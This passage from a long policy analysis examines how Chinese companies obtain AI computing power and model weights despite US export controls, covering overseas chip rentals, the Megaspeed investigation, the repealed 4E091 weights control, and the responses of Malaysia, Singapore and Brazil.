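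ChinaTalk made its own count of each source of supply, in H100-equivalents:

| Source | ChinaTalk's estimate | ChinaTalk's range | Other estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million | King: 670,000 |
| Made in China | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | |
| Bought abroad legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.3 million | Epoch AI: 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million) |

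By these figures, the chips inside China come to about 1.8 million, and rentals add 56 percent. King's smaller total would add 37 percent. An increase of between a third and a half therefore seems better supported than "at least 60 percent", but renting would still be one of China's two largest sources of computing power.

ChinaTalk's rental figure is the least certain in the table. The author estimated ranges for known projects, the largest of which is a cluster that ByteDance uses through Oracle in Johor, Malaysia. He added a multiplier, which can only be a guess, to account for undiscovered rentals. He then ran a simulation that repeatedly drew random values from each range, and took the median result.

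A ChinaTalk colleague, Nick Corvino, independently arrived at almost the same total of 2.8 million by estimating how much computing China's AI services need. He calculated that they need at least 558,000 H100-equivalents, then assumed that 20 percent of China's chips are working at any given moment. At 10 percent the answer would be 5.6 million, and at 30 percent it would be 1.9 million. Because his result depends so heavily on that assumption, the agreement is weak evidence for either estimate.

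Some reported rentals may also not have started yet. ByteDance's deal for 36,000 B200s in Malaysia, equivalent to about 90,000 H100s, was still a plan when the Wall Street Journal reported on it. A Chinese company may also use chips abroad to serve foreign customers, which adds to its revenue but not to the computing power available in China. ByteDance earns about a quarter of its revenue outside China, according to The Decoder.

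Distance doesn't seem to prevent Chinese companies from using these chips for large training runs, although ChinaTalk doubts they can because of the delay in sending data so far. The chips in a cluster have to exchange data with each other very quickly, but the developer can be far away. Training runs for days or weeks without needing quick replies from anyone, as Fortune (2025) explained in an article about Johor's data centres. A group of Chinese engineers reportedly avoided the slow transfer by flying to Malaysia with their data on hard drives.

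Other gaps could push the figure up. ChinaTalk reported many stories of Chinese customers pressing small specialist cloud companies for capacity, but didn't know how many of the companies had agreed. It also doubted that Chinese-made chips deliver their advertised performance. If they don't, China's domestic supply is smaller than it looks and rentals matter more.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed International shows how hard it can be to tell a rental business from a smuggling route. Like the invented company M, it owns chips in Malaysia, but its office is in Singapore, like R's, and it began as the subsidiary of a Chinese group, like S.

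Thairath, summarising a Bloomberg investigation, reports that the gaming company 7Road Holdings sold its Singapore subsidiary in about March 2023, five months after the first US chip controls. The buyer was a British Virgin Islands company controlled by Megaspeed's founder, Alice Huang. Senator Cotton's office called 7Road government-owned, while Tom's Hardware wrote that state investors backed it. Fakti.bg's *Nvidia scandal widens* reports that the holding company Swiftdata now owns Megaspeed, whose Malaysian subsidiary is Speedmatrix.

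The sale mattered because of the headquarters test. If it was genuine, Megaspeed no longer had a parent in China and could buy advanced chips much as any other Singaporean company could.

The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* found in October 2025 that the Malaysian subsidiary had bought nearly $2 billion of Nvidia products, mostly from the US branch of a Chinese company under US sanctions for supplying the Chinese military. Tom's Hardware identifies the seller as Aivres Systems, the Californian arm of Inspur. Using Malaysian and Indonesian customs data, Bloomberg later counted at least $4.6 billion and about 136,000 chips by November 2025. More than half of the chips were from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200.

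The New York Times reported that the chips went to data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia that appeared to serve customers in China remotely. Most lawyers thought such rentals were legal at the time. The best-documented Chinese connection is a loan, which a test based on shareholdings would miss. Reuters reported in *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) that Apex Enterprise Solutions, Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, lent money to Speedmatrix in 2024, and that Speedmatrix pledged its entire business as collateral. Speedmatrix had assets of about $2.14 billion at the end of that year.

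The suspicion of smuggling rests largely on Bloomberg's report that Nvidia had catalogued Megaspeed servers equivalent to some 86,000 chips, 50,000 fewer than customs data showed. Epoch AI counts the missing chips as about 111,000 H100-equivalents in its list of alleged diversions, but its model includes the possibility that none went to China. Some could have been waiting for installation. Senator Cotton wrote in an October 2025 letter that US officials had found controlled chips still in their boxes at a Malaysian data centre.

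The location of the chips also affects the national estimates. A chip in Johor that serves a Chinese customer belongs in the rental total, and a chip in Shenzhen belongs in the smuggling total. Including all $4.6 billion of Megaspeed's chips in the rental total and its missing chips in the smuggling total would count 50,000 chips twice.

Three governments are investigating. The dates below come from Reuters; Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026), which summarises a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments; The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences* (2026); The Business Times' *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports* (2026); and Malaysiakini's *Cops probing alleged Nvidia chip diversion since April 2025, says Saifuddin*.

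| Date | Who acted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | US Commerce Department | Opened an investigation into Megaspeed |
| February 2025 | Singapore police and customs | Opened an investigation into several companies, including Megaspeed, over possible false declarations about servers |
| April 2025 | Malaysian police | Began investigating whether smugglers were using Malaysia as a transit hub |
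| May 2025 | Commerce | Asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed |
| June 2025 | Nvidia | Put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list |
| 24 June 2025 | BIS and Singapore police | Inspected Megaspeed and interviewed Huang |
| February 2026 | Singapore police | Concluded that there was insufficient evidence of declaration offences by Huang |
| 13 November 2026 | Malaysian trade ministry | Denied having cleared Megaspeed or Speedmatrix; announced no finding of wrongdoing |
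| 16 November 2026 | Commerce and Justice | Published their timeline; announced no charges against Megaspeed |
| 23 November 2026 | Commerce | Added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List |

Singapore's police have concluded their investigation of only one person, Huang. They gave her a stern warning for playing down her role in Megaspeed and barred her from returning to Singapore. They are still investigating the company and six other people, none of whom has been in Singapore since the inquiry began. The police want to know whether servers declared for Malaysia were sent elsewhere. Malaysia's trade ministry and customs are checking the same thing.

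Megaspeed says that its business is lawful, that it complies with US export controls, and that it has hired an American law firm to count its chips. A credible count would explain much of the gap of 50,000 chips. Malaysiakini cites reports that the company bought $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips between June 2024 and February 2026. If so, it was still receiving chips eight months after Nvidia stopped selling to it, perhaps from server makers or on older orders.

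The seven companies on the Entity List are from Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand and include Speedmatrix, Swiftdata and Apex. BIS had to name each of them because it had suspended the Affiliates Rule. Alibaba called the listing of Apex "erroneous" and denied that Apex ever diverted controlled chips. The listing reflects official suspicion and does not prove a crime.

It is also unclear how much the listing adds. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, pointed out that BIS had not given the companies a "Footnote 4" designation, which extends the restrictions to more foreign-made goods produced with American technology. Since Nvidia's chips come from Taiwan, he argued, the listing would do almost nothing to stop Megaspeed buying them. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* counters that a separate worldwide rule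 already covers the advanced chips, which seems to be right. Under the November rule, BIS considers license applications for Malaysia case by case, but it will presume denial for listed companies.

### Other cases and the routes they used

ByteDance and Tencent have rented openly from operators they don't own. Since February 2025 ByteDance has leased H100 servers in Malaysia from Aolani Cloud. A group of investors, including a Singaporean venture capital firm, set up Aolani in 2023 with a holding company in the Cayman Islands. A planned cluster of 36,000 B200s would extend the arrangement. Nvidia raised no objection and said the deal complied with export controls, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*. The B200s have an aggregate total processing performance (TPP) of about 1.3 billion, 108 times the limit that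 BIS set in November 2026, so Aolani would now need a licence.

In December 2025, Tencent agreed to pay a cloud provider in Japan $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, according to the think tank Carnegie Endowment (2026). Japan is not one of the five countries for which the November rule requires a licence for each shipment, so BIS would depend on the suppliers' checks.

ByteDance has also rented computing power from Oracle, an American company with data centres abroad. Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Nishball (2025), of SemiAnalysis, credit the partnership with making Johor what they call the world's second-largest AI hub.

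There is much less evidence about Moonshot AI, a Beijing developer. NDTV Profit writes that the US government accused the company of using Nvidia chips in East Asian data centres, and that other reports described attempts to get access through Europe. The article doesn't give the number of chips or name an operator. The allegation suggests that a developer smaller than ByteDance could find computing capacity abroad, but it isn't enough to estimate how much.

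Smugglers instead move the machines themselves. US prosecutors allege that employees of the server maker Supermicro sent $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware to a front company that redirected servers to China. Epoch AI estimates that this hardware amounts to about 141,000 H100-equivalents. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading suppliers about who would use their servers. According to CNA's *Probe on Nvidia exports* (2025), the law minister, K Shanmugam, said the servers had gone to Malaysia but he didn't know whether they had stayed there. A control on remote access would do little about either case, because the accused were allegedly already breaking the law.

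### What indirect indicators can show

After the first chip controls, the share of Nvidia's revenue billed to customers with Singapore addresses rose from 8 to 22 percent, according to a JPMorgan report that NDTV Profit summarises. Nvidia stopped publishing the figure in July 2025. Diversion may explain part of the rise, but a billing address doesn't show where the chips were shipped. Bangkok Post's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* reports that a senior Singaporean official said in early 2025 that chips shipped to Singapore made up less than 1 percent of Nvidia's revenue, even though buyers there made up more than a fifth of its billing.

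An American cloud company that buys chips for all its Asian data centres through a Singapore office would raise the share just as a smuggler would. The figure still helps in deciding where to look, because it shows that more orders were passing through companies in Singapore, where few of the chips stayed.

Customs data are better because they record goods crossing a border, and Bloomberg used them to count Megaspeed's imports. But they can't show who used the chips afterwards, or whether a smuggler re-exported them under a false description.

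Satellite images can help researchers estimate how much computing power a site holds, but they don't show who uses it. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* (2026) estimates that one campus in Johor holds 584,000 H100-equivalents, based partly on the cooling equipment visible from above. That campus could account for anywhere from none to 87 percent of King's figure, depending on how much of it Chinese companies rented. Epoch AI lists the owner of the chips as unknown.

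Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit*, written after visits to several Chinese companies including Moonshot, concludes that shortages of computing power are holding back Chinese AI. It cites an estimate that OpenAI alone has about as much computing power as the whole Chinese industry. Complaints from Chinese developers are rough evidence that renting has not ended the shortage, though it may have eased it.

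### Renting compared with owning

For training, a rented cluster can be better than anything a Chinese company may legally own. King reports that H200 licences are capped at 75,000 chips per customer. A company that received its full allowance would have an aggregate TPP of about 1.19 billion, slightly less than ByteDance's planned cluster in Malaysia. Smuggled chips can be just as new, but they often arrive in batches of dozens or hundreds, cost up to twice the normal price and come without Nvidia's support. This makes them harder to build into one large cluster.

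DeepSeek's V3 model gives an idea of what these quantities mean. DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, which count as one H100-equivalent each. If the work divided perfectly among the chips, the same run would take:

| Rented hardware | H100-equivalents | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 757 H100s, just under the November limit | 757 | 153 days |
| All of M's 2,000 H100s | 2,000 | 58 days |
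| Tencent's 15,000 B200s | 37,500 | 3 days |
| ByteDance's planned 36,000 B200s | 90,000 | 31 hours |

A customer could do the run in the first row without a licence, though DeepSeek's figure leaves out the experiments before the final run. Corvino also suspects that DeepSeek understated how much computing power it used, and multiplies the figure by 1.5, which would lengthen the run in the first row to 230 days.

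Corvino estimates that all the training in China would occupy about 128,000 H100-equivalents. If he is even roughly right, a fifth of King's 670,000 would match that. Rentals could then matter more than one would expect from a 37 percent increase, because they supply large groups of the newest chips for the work that China's own supply handles worst.

How much a customer loses when it is cut off depends on who owns the servers. M owns its servers and could shut S out at once, but the Malaysian ministry explained that Speedmatrix was a tenant that brought its own. When Megaspeed's landlord, a data centre company owned by Bain Capital, evicted it, Megaspeed lost its space and power but presumably kept its machines. Such an eviction could make the chips harder to trace.

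Officials have acted much more slowly than a landlord can. Commerce opened its investigation in 2024, Nvidia cut off Megaspeed in June 2025, and the listing followed 17 months later. Malaysia has since advised its data centres not to serve the seven companies.

Operators also have financial reasons to avoid closing accounts. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's new capacity in contracts lasting five to seven years. Tencent's deal works out at $80,000 a chip, compared with roughly $69,000 a chip for the hardware in ByteDance's planned cluster. The contracts may differ in length and what they include, but the prices suggest a large tenant can pay for most or all of the equipment it uses. A provider that has borrowed to buy chips for one customer may not survive losing that customer.

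A company that owns its chips can keep using them after its supplier cuts it off, though it can't easily replace them, while a company that rents chips keeps only its models. The engineers who carried hard drives to Malaysia planned to take their models back to China, according to Fortune (2025), citing the Wall Street Journal.

Companies that train models on rented chips wouldn't necessarily need rented chips to run them. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese customers legally bought about 1.5 million H20s, a chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. The H20 has only about 15 percent of an H200's arithmetic speed, but its fast memory arguably makes it better than an H100 at answering users' requests. A company could train its model in Johor, lose its account, and still serve customers from Shanghai on chips it had bought legally.

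## Model weights: taking a copy and using a hosted model

A company that loses access to rented chips keeps the models it trained on them, and it could also get a finished model without training one. Suppose L, an AI laboratory in California, has trained an advanced model on chips in Virginia and keeps the weights private. X could try to obtain a copy of the weights, or it could send questions to the model over the internet without one.

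### Why rules for chips fit weights badly

Officials can control chips partly because few factories make them and somebody has to carry them across a border. Weights are easier to copy and move. A model with 600 billion weights, stored at one byte each, is a 600-gigabyte file that fits on a portable drive and can be sent from California to Shanghai in about 80 minutes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. L would still have its own copy, so nobody there would notice anything missing.

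A government also can't recall a copy of the weights. If X obtained 250 servers illegally, officials could try to cut off spare parts and replacements, and the servers would eventually wear out. X's copy doesn't wear out, although it loses value as better models appear. L could sell X a one-year licence that requires X to delete the file afterwards, but neither L nor BIS could check that X had deleted every copy.

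Weights are also harder to measure. BIS can classify a chip from the figures on its data sheet. For its only control on weights, BIS chose to measure the computing used to train the model. Anyone with a copy of L's model can count its weights, but the file doesn't show how much computing L used to train them, so officials would need L's own records.

X may not need a copy of the weights for tasks such as writing software or translating documents. M could run L's model in Malaysia and sell X the answers. A rule about sending weights abroad would then apply to L's delivery to M, but X would never receive the weights. X would be in a weaker position than if it held a copy, because it couldn't study or alter the weights, and M could log its questions and close its account.

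### Classification 4E091

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have imposed the first export controls on model weights, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* (2025). BIS created a new classification for them, 4E091. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) justifies controlling weights on the grounds that a model's general design and code are often public, or easier to reverse-engineer than new weights are to train. It also argues that sending an advanced model abroad raises the risk of theft, even when the recipient is trustworthy and the country is an ally.

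The control applied to closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). That is ten times the figure at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk. At the peak 16-bit speeds of the chips, the time needed to reach it would be:

| Cluster | Time to reach 10^26 operations |
|---|---|
| 758 H100s, just over the November 2026 limit | 4.2 years |
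| All of M's 2,000 H100s | 585 days |
| ByteDance's planned 36,000 B200s in Malaysia | 14 days |

If X had rented all of M's chips for a year, it could have used at most 6.2 × 10^25 operations to train its model, so the model would have fallen outside 4E091, which BIS intended to cover only the largest models.

The threshold could also rise with the quality of published models. The regulations exempt "published" information, meaning information anyone can obtain, so 4E091 didn't cover models whose weights the developer had released to the public. The regulatory text, which AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) reproduces, also excludes a closed model if its training took fewer operations than a developer would need to match the most advanced published model on an aggregate of widely used benchmarks. If matching that model would take 3 × 10^26 operations, the control would start at that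 figure, and L could send a model trained with 2 × 10^26 to Shanghai without a licence under 4E091.

BIS presumably saw little point in controlling a model no better than one anybody could download. But this meant a Chinese developer could loosen the American control by publishing a very good model. The number of operations needed to match a model is also hard to determine, because more skilled developers need fewer. A developer could ask BIS to confirm that its model was below the threshold.

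#### Models trained outside the United States

The rule also covered weights that had never been in the United States, because BIS treated a data centre as a plant that produces weights. If the data centre contained chips subject to the EAR, any model above the threshold produced there was also subject to the EAR, wherever the developer then sent it. Further training, fine-tuning (extra training for a particular task) or quantization (storing the weights as shorter numbers) abroad did not remove a model from the control.

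If T, the French company, had trained its model in France on enough Nvidia chips, it would therefore have needed to follow US export law before sending the model to a customer in Brazil. Under the same rule, X would have needed a US licence to download its own weights to Shanghai after a training run on ByteDance's planned cluster, and BIS would have reviewed the application with a presumption of denial.

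BIS also told cloud companies that renting out computing to train such a model was a red flag if the customer's headquarters or ultimate parent was outside the United States, Taiwan and 17 close partners such as Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom. The cloud company was supposed to ask in advance whether the customer meant to export the model and, if so, apply for a licence or tell the customer to get one. Otherwise it risked aiding a violation.

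#### Subsidiaries and their parents

A company needed a licence to send controlled weights to any country, but a licence exception covered recipients from the 19 places. It looked at both where the recipient was and where its ultimate parent had its headquarters:

| L sends weights to | Recipient's ultimate parent | Result under the 2025 rule |
|---|---|---|
| T in Paris | French | No individual licence, if T stored them securely |
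| L's own subsidiary in Singapore | American | No individual licence, if the subsidiary stored them securely |
| L's own subsidiary in Shanghai | American | Licence needed |
| M in Malaysia | Malaysian | Licence needed; BIS would presume refusal |
| S in Singapore, or an office of S in Paris | Chinese | Licence needed; BIS would presume refusal |

BIS was much stricter about weights than about chips. M is Malaysian and has no Chinese owners, yet it would have faced the same presumption as S. Malaysian companies could have received chips fairly easily, up to a national allocation of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027 (nearly 50,000 H100s), but not a copy of L's model. The difference makes sense if BIS was mainly worried about theft, because copying L's weights from M would give a thief the whole model, while stealing a server would give them only that server.

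"Securely" meant meeting three of the guidelines BIS had written for approved data centres. The rule therefore set a security standard for American models stored abroad, as well as limiting who could have them.

### What the repeal left

Companies never had to comply with any of this, because BIS announced on 13 May 2025, two days before most of the rule's requirements would have applied, that it would not enforce them. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) lists the reasons as the burden on industry, tension with countries in the second tier, and harm to American innovation. These are mostly objections to the worldwide system for chips. BIS did not give a separate reason for dropping the control on weights, and it treats the repeal as a formality in its summary of the November 2026 rule.

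Holland & Knight confirms that the November rule removed both classification 4E091 and the provision on models trained abroad. BIS kept the matching provision for chips, according to Morrison Foerster. A chip made in Taiwan is still subject to US export law worldwide, but the weights of a model that T trains on it generally aren't.

L's weights are still subject to the EAR because L made them in the United States and hasn't published them. But they are no longer on the Commerce Control List, and unlisted items need no licence for most destinations, including China. A model built for a controlled purpose, such as guiding missiles, might come under another classification, but a general-purpose model probably would not.

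A few restrictions depend on the recipient or the use. L would need a licence to send its weights to most companies on the Entity List, because they can't receive anything subject to the EAR without one. While the Affiliates Rule is suspended, L could send the weights to a listed company's separately incorporated subsidiary without a licence, provided that L had no reason to think the subsidiary was a front. L would also need a licence if it knew that the model would go to certain military-intelligence users or help with certain weapons. In this example, X is not on the list and L has no such knowledge, so L could apparently email X its weights.

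BIS's May 2025 guidance on training models for Chinese companies doesn't change this, because L trained its model for itself and then sold X a copy. If L had trained the model because X had ordered it, the guidance would be much more relevant.

The November 2026 rule covers some sales of finished models indirectly, by controlling the chips used to train them. BIS wrote that the rule applies when a data centre's customer is "providing SI models to" a restricted company. If L had trained its model on 1,000 of M's chips and then sold X a copy, M might need a licence for its rental to L. But L's chips are in Virginia, so the rule doesn't cover them. X could therefore lawfully receive a model that L had trained on 50,000 B200s, even though BIS would presume that it should refuse X a single one.

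### Four routes to L's model

X could buy L, license the weights, use a copy that M hosts, or ask its questions through R's account. This is how the US rules apply to each:

| Route | With 4E091 in force | In December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| X buys L | CFIUS can review the purchase; sending the weights to Shanghai needs a licence | CFIUS can review the purchase |
| L licenses a copy to X | Licence needed; BIS presumes refusal | No licence unless the recipient or use is restricted |
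| M hosts a copy and sells X the answers | L needs a licence to send M the copy; BIS presumes refusal | M needs a licence if the hosting gives restricted companies more than 12 million TPP |
| R opens an account with L and resells access to S | No control on the questions or answers | No control while L's servers are in the United States |

#### Buying the developer

X would gain control of a US business, so CFIUS could review the deal and perhaps clear it on condition that the weights stay in California. Such a condition matters more now because the EAR would no longer stop X from moving them.

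CFIUS's power to review a small stake, however, may depend on whether L makes critical technologies. The Treasury Department's definition of that term includes items on the Commerce Control List that BIS controls for certain reasons, such as regional stability. BIS had controlled weights under the regional stability section of the EAR, so weights under 4E091 qualified. Removing 4E091 from the list therefore appears to remove those weights from the definition.

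If X bought 10 percent of L with an observer seat, CFIUS could still have jurisdiction on another ground, such as L's chip designs or the sensitive personal data it holds. The weights alone would not give CFIUS jurisdiction or require X to file before closing. This change seems to date from 19 November 2026, not May 2025. BIS had told its enforcement staff to ignore the rule, but 4E091 stayed on the list in the meantime, and the Treasury's definition depends on the list. A careful lawyer would have filed for a deal closing in 2026, though it is unclear how many parties noticed.

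X might also buy only L's Singapore subsidiary, which holds a copy of the weights to serve Asian customers. The file would stay where it is and keep the same legal owner. As with an American company's data centre in Malaysia, CFIUS probably couldn't review the purchase. Under 4E091, the licence exception would have stopped covering further deliveries as soon as the subsidiary had a Chinese parent, but it is less clear what would have happened to the copy it already had. Today L could keep sending updates, and only Singapore's government would be well placed to review the sale.

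#### Licensing the weights

CFIUS could not normally review a licence, so L's own interest in keeping the weights private is now the main obstacle. If L were British, ministers could call in the licence for review as an asset acquisition.

L could attach conditions to the licence, for example that X must not pass the weights to anyone else. If X broke a condition, L could sue, possibly in a Chinese court, but winning would not get the copies back.

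#### Having an intermediary host the model

Suppose L licenses a copy of its model weights to M, which runs the model on 2,000 H100s and sells its answers to companies across Asia. L can send the weights to Malaysia without an export licence.

What M may do for X depends on how BIS counts. BIS says that its rule is meant to prevent the use of chips for "training or running" advanced models, so hosting is not automatically exempt. But the 12 million TPP limit suits customers who rent whole machines, whereas a hosted model usually answers many customers on the same chips. If S's requests take up 40 percent of M's chips, there are at least three ways to count them:

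| Reading | S's aggregate TPP | Does M need a licence? |
|---|---|---|
| S gets the chips' time in proportion to its requests | 800 chips, or 12.7 million | Yes |
| S has access to the whole service | 2,000 chips, or 31.7 million | Yes |
| S gets answers and no access to computing power | None | No |

The proportional reading seems best, because the rule covers power provided "to or for" a restricted company and the second reading would count a customer who asked one question a month as using every chip. But the proportional reading is awkward to apply because S's share changes by the minute. BIS treated customers who used a program on someone else's server as receiving no software in its advisory opinions, which supports the third reading. However, the November rule also covers indirect access to computing power. A cautious operator would measure restricted customers' peak use.

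M could also let X upload its own data to fine-tune the model. M would then be doing the fine-tuning on X's behalf, which comes closer to BIS's examples about training for a restricted company. The fine-tuned weights could stay on M's servers for as long as X paid, so X would have its own model without holding a copy.

#### Querying through a reseller's account

R can open an account with L in its own name, build a simple website and pass S's questions on to L's model. L's records would show a Singaporean software company with a lot of traffic. This route is cheaper for X than the others, and R needs no chips of its own.

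Under the reasoning of the 2014 advisory opinion, S receives no export of software, and L's servers in Virginia are outside the November rule. If L served R from a data centre in Malaysia instead, the rule could apply, but only if S used the equivalent of about 758 H100s. Many companies could get the answers they need with far less computing power.

L still has duties as a US person and under Treasury sanctions, but neither would cover a supermarket chain in Shanghai. Whether S may use L's model usually depends on L's own terms of service. L can enforce them by closing R's account, but R can open another in a different company's name.

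### Training on another model's answers

X might go beyond translation and use R's account to send L's model millions of questions, collect the answers and train its own model on them, a technique called distillation. X would get a model that imitates L's without having L's weights.

No US export rule appears to prohibit distillation itself, meaning training a new model on a hosted model's answers. 4E091 would not have helped much, because it covered weights, not answers. The provision on models trained abroad would have covered X's new model only if X had used at least 10^26 operations on chips subject to the EAR. Distillation is attractive largely because it takes less computing, so the typical distilled model would have been below that threshold.

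The November 2026 rule could require a licence for the chips on which X trains if X rents enough of them from M, whether the training data came from L or from the public internet. BIS lists "algorithmic theft" among the things an adversary might do with advanced computing. That phrase explains why BIS wants to limit the computing but doesn't create an offence.

The May 2025 BIS guidance probably warns about letting US chips be used to train Chinese AI models, since Mondaq's longer account of it concerns computing items and services. WilmerHale's *US Export Controls On "AI Diffusion" Officially Paused* (2025) instead describes a warning about letting US AI models be used to train Chinese ones, which would mean BIS had already addressed distillation.

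L would have to rely on private law. Its terms of service might forbid customers from training competing models on its answers, in which case R would break them by helping S do it. S and X never agreed to the terms, so a contract claim against them would be harder. L could argue that they stole trade secrets, but it would have to explain how answers it sold to customers were secret. A copyright claim is also uncertain, because it isn't clear that anyone owns the copyright in text a model generates. A lawsuit would also come after X had trained its model, which would be as hard for L to recover as a copy of its own weights.

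### Whether to control weights again

The main argument for a new control is that a copy can't be recalled, so a government has to act before L sends it. If BIS mistakenly approves one order of chips for X, it can refuse the next, but it has no similar remedy once X has a copy of the weights.

A narrow control would also cost little. Few developers can afford training runs of 10^26 operations, and those few already keep the records that BIS would need. They would also rarely want to sell copies to Chinese companies. That is equally an argument that the control is unnecessary, but L might want to transfer copies if it were short of money, if a Chinese investor made access a condition of a large investment, or if it wanted hosts like M to run copies for it across Asia. Unlike chip controls, a licence requirement would block those transfers.

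The controls are easier to criticise over theft, because a thief won't apply for a licence. But the 2025 rule could have made theft harder, because it allowed copies abroad without an individual licence only if the recipient stored them securely. Now that the rule is gone, that export condition no longer applies to L's copy in Singapore, and L can choose how well to protect it.

The most serious objection is that X may be able to download a published model nearly as good as L's, in which case a control on L's weights denies X only the difference between the two. BIS conceded this in 2025 by letting the threshold rise with the best published model. A control might delay X by a few months when open models are close behind, and by much longer when they aren't. A short delay could still be worth having if L's newest model were far better at, for example, finding flaws in software that hospitals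 depend on.

Restricting published weights would be a very different policy. The EAR exempt published information, and researchers use open models to study how models work, test their safety and build on each other's results. Once a developer has posted a model online, thousands of people around the world may have copies, so the restriction would have to come before publication. That would give officials a veto over what American researchers may release, while foreign developers kept publishing.

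Even a control on closed weights can hinder research, because showing the weights to a foreign colleague could be a deemed export. If a company or other organisation was from one of the 19 listed places, the 2025 rule exempted its permanent regular employees, so L could have employed an Indian engineer and given her access to the weights without a licence. The exemption did not clearly cover visiting students or outside contractors. The problem would have been small at the threshold of 10^26 operations, since few universities have weights for models trained with that much compute, but it would grow quickly if BIS lowered the threshold.

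The provision on models trained abroad would be harder to justify to allies. It would require a French company to ask Washington before exporting a model it had trained in France, because of the chips it had used. Without it, however, X could train a model on a large cluster in Malaysia and download it freely, if BIS had licensed the chips or nobody had noticed the rental. Limiting the provision to models that restricted companies train or order would cover X but not T.

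None of these controls would affect S's questions to L through R's account. To limit those questions, a government would need a rule about customers of hosted models. The House version of the Remote Access Security Act might allow one, since it covers access over a network to anything under US export jurisdiction. BIS could argue that S remotely uses L's weights, or at least L's chips, when it asks a question. A sensible rule would probably apply only to very large accounts or to models with dangerous abilities, because otherwise L would need to investigate every foreign user, even those asking harmless questions.

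The Senate version would be much less useful. It covers only cloud infrastructure services and only items on the Commerce Control List, which no longer includes weights. The chips in Virginia are on the list, but S would not be renting them. If Congress passed the Senate text, BIS could require a licence for S to rent L's chips but would still have no clear power over S's use of L's model.

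## How host countries and suppliers respond

BIS has no police powers in Malaysia. To enforce a rule on chip rentals there, it relies on the company renting out the chips to identify its customer, on the chipmaker to question that company, and on the Malaysian government to support the checks or at least not to obstruct them.

The United States also uses threats. In the summary of the November 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that the Commerce Department would watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and consider import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips, and a lower status for them in the US export control system. Foreign persons involved in evasion could face Entity List designations or temporary export bans. Import restrictions could also hurt companies that have never bought an AI chip, such as a Malaysian furniture maker. The summary does not define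 what counts as tolerating evasion, so host governments have to guess how much checking is enough.

### Malaysia

Johari Abdul Ghani, Malaysia's minister for investment, trade and industry, told data centre operators on 18 November to follow US rules or not operate in the country. Malaysia has a lot of investment at stake. Data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2 percent of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026, or RM123.5 billion, according to The Straits Times' *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (2026). The United States was its largest foreign investor, with about RM60 billion, against about RM38 billion from China.

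Since July 2025, companies have needed a Malaysian permit to export, re-export or tranship high-performance American AI chips, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (2026). The permit requirement would stop a Malaysian company from quietly sending servers to Shanghai, but it doesn't cover a Shanghai company logging in to servers that stay in Malaysia.

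The government is drafting a law that would make operators disclose where their facilities are, who runs them, which hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies) they serve, how many AI chips they import and how much electricity they use. R and S are not hyperscalers, so M might never have to name them.

The law will also come late. Johari's ministry doesn't yet have details of operators' customers in China, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026), and the Digital Ministry expects the bill to reach Parliament in 2027. Operators with large Chinese customers need a US licence by 17 February. Unless Johari's ministry collects the customer details before the law takes effect, it will learn who those operators are only after they have had to choose between applying for a licence and cutting customers off.

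Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, thinks the lack of data is understandable because nobody had required operators to disclose their customers, and most operators are bound by confidentiality agreements. He suggests a confidential reporting system. That would remove one excuse for not disclosing customers, but it wouldn't help an operator that doesn't know who its users are.

Malaysia acted faster against named companies. On 24 November, after BIS put Megaspeed and six related companies on the Entity List, the ministry said that operators would be advised not to host the seven, lease them space or provide them with services. This goes further than the listing, which restricts the supply of goods but not the leasing of space. But this is only advice, and it covers only seven companies. Ownership can also change quickly. Megaspeed described MSFusion, one of the seven, as a wholly owned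 subsidiary in 2024, but by 2026 MSFusion's only shareholder was a Cayman Islands company.

### The other four countries

Singapore has been more guarded. Its ministries said they were studying the rule and talking to US officials about "trusted access" for Singaporean companies, according to The Business Times' *Singapore to 'carefully' study new US advanced semiconductor export controls*. They also said they do not condone companies using their association with Singapore to get round other countries' export controls. Josephine Teo, the digital development minister, promised to investigate companies that break Singapore's own laws. This commitment is narrower because a rental to S could breach US rules without breaking any Singaporean law.

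BIS considers a government's cooperation when making licensing decisions, and Singapore can argue that cooperation has to work both ways. In CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions*, Teo says Singapore was already investigating Megaspeed but realised only around June 2025 that BIS was also interested. Its investigators then got very little information from the American server maker Supermicro, and told US officials about this.

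Brazil's government has set up a task force to measure the rule's effects. According to Folha de Pernambuco's *Governo Lula avalia contestar restrições dos EUA à venda de chips*, officials had not ruled out negotiating or contesting the rule, but they had made no decision and were not very worried. They recognised that American control over the chip supply gives Washington a strong position.

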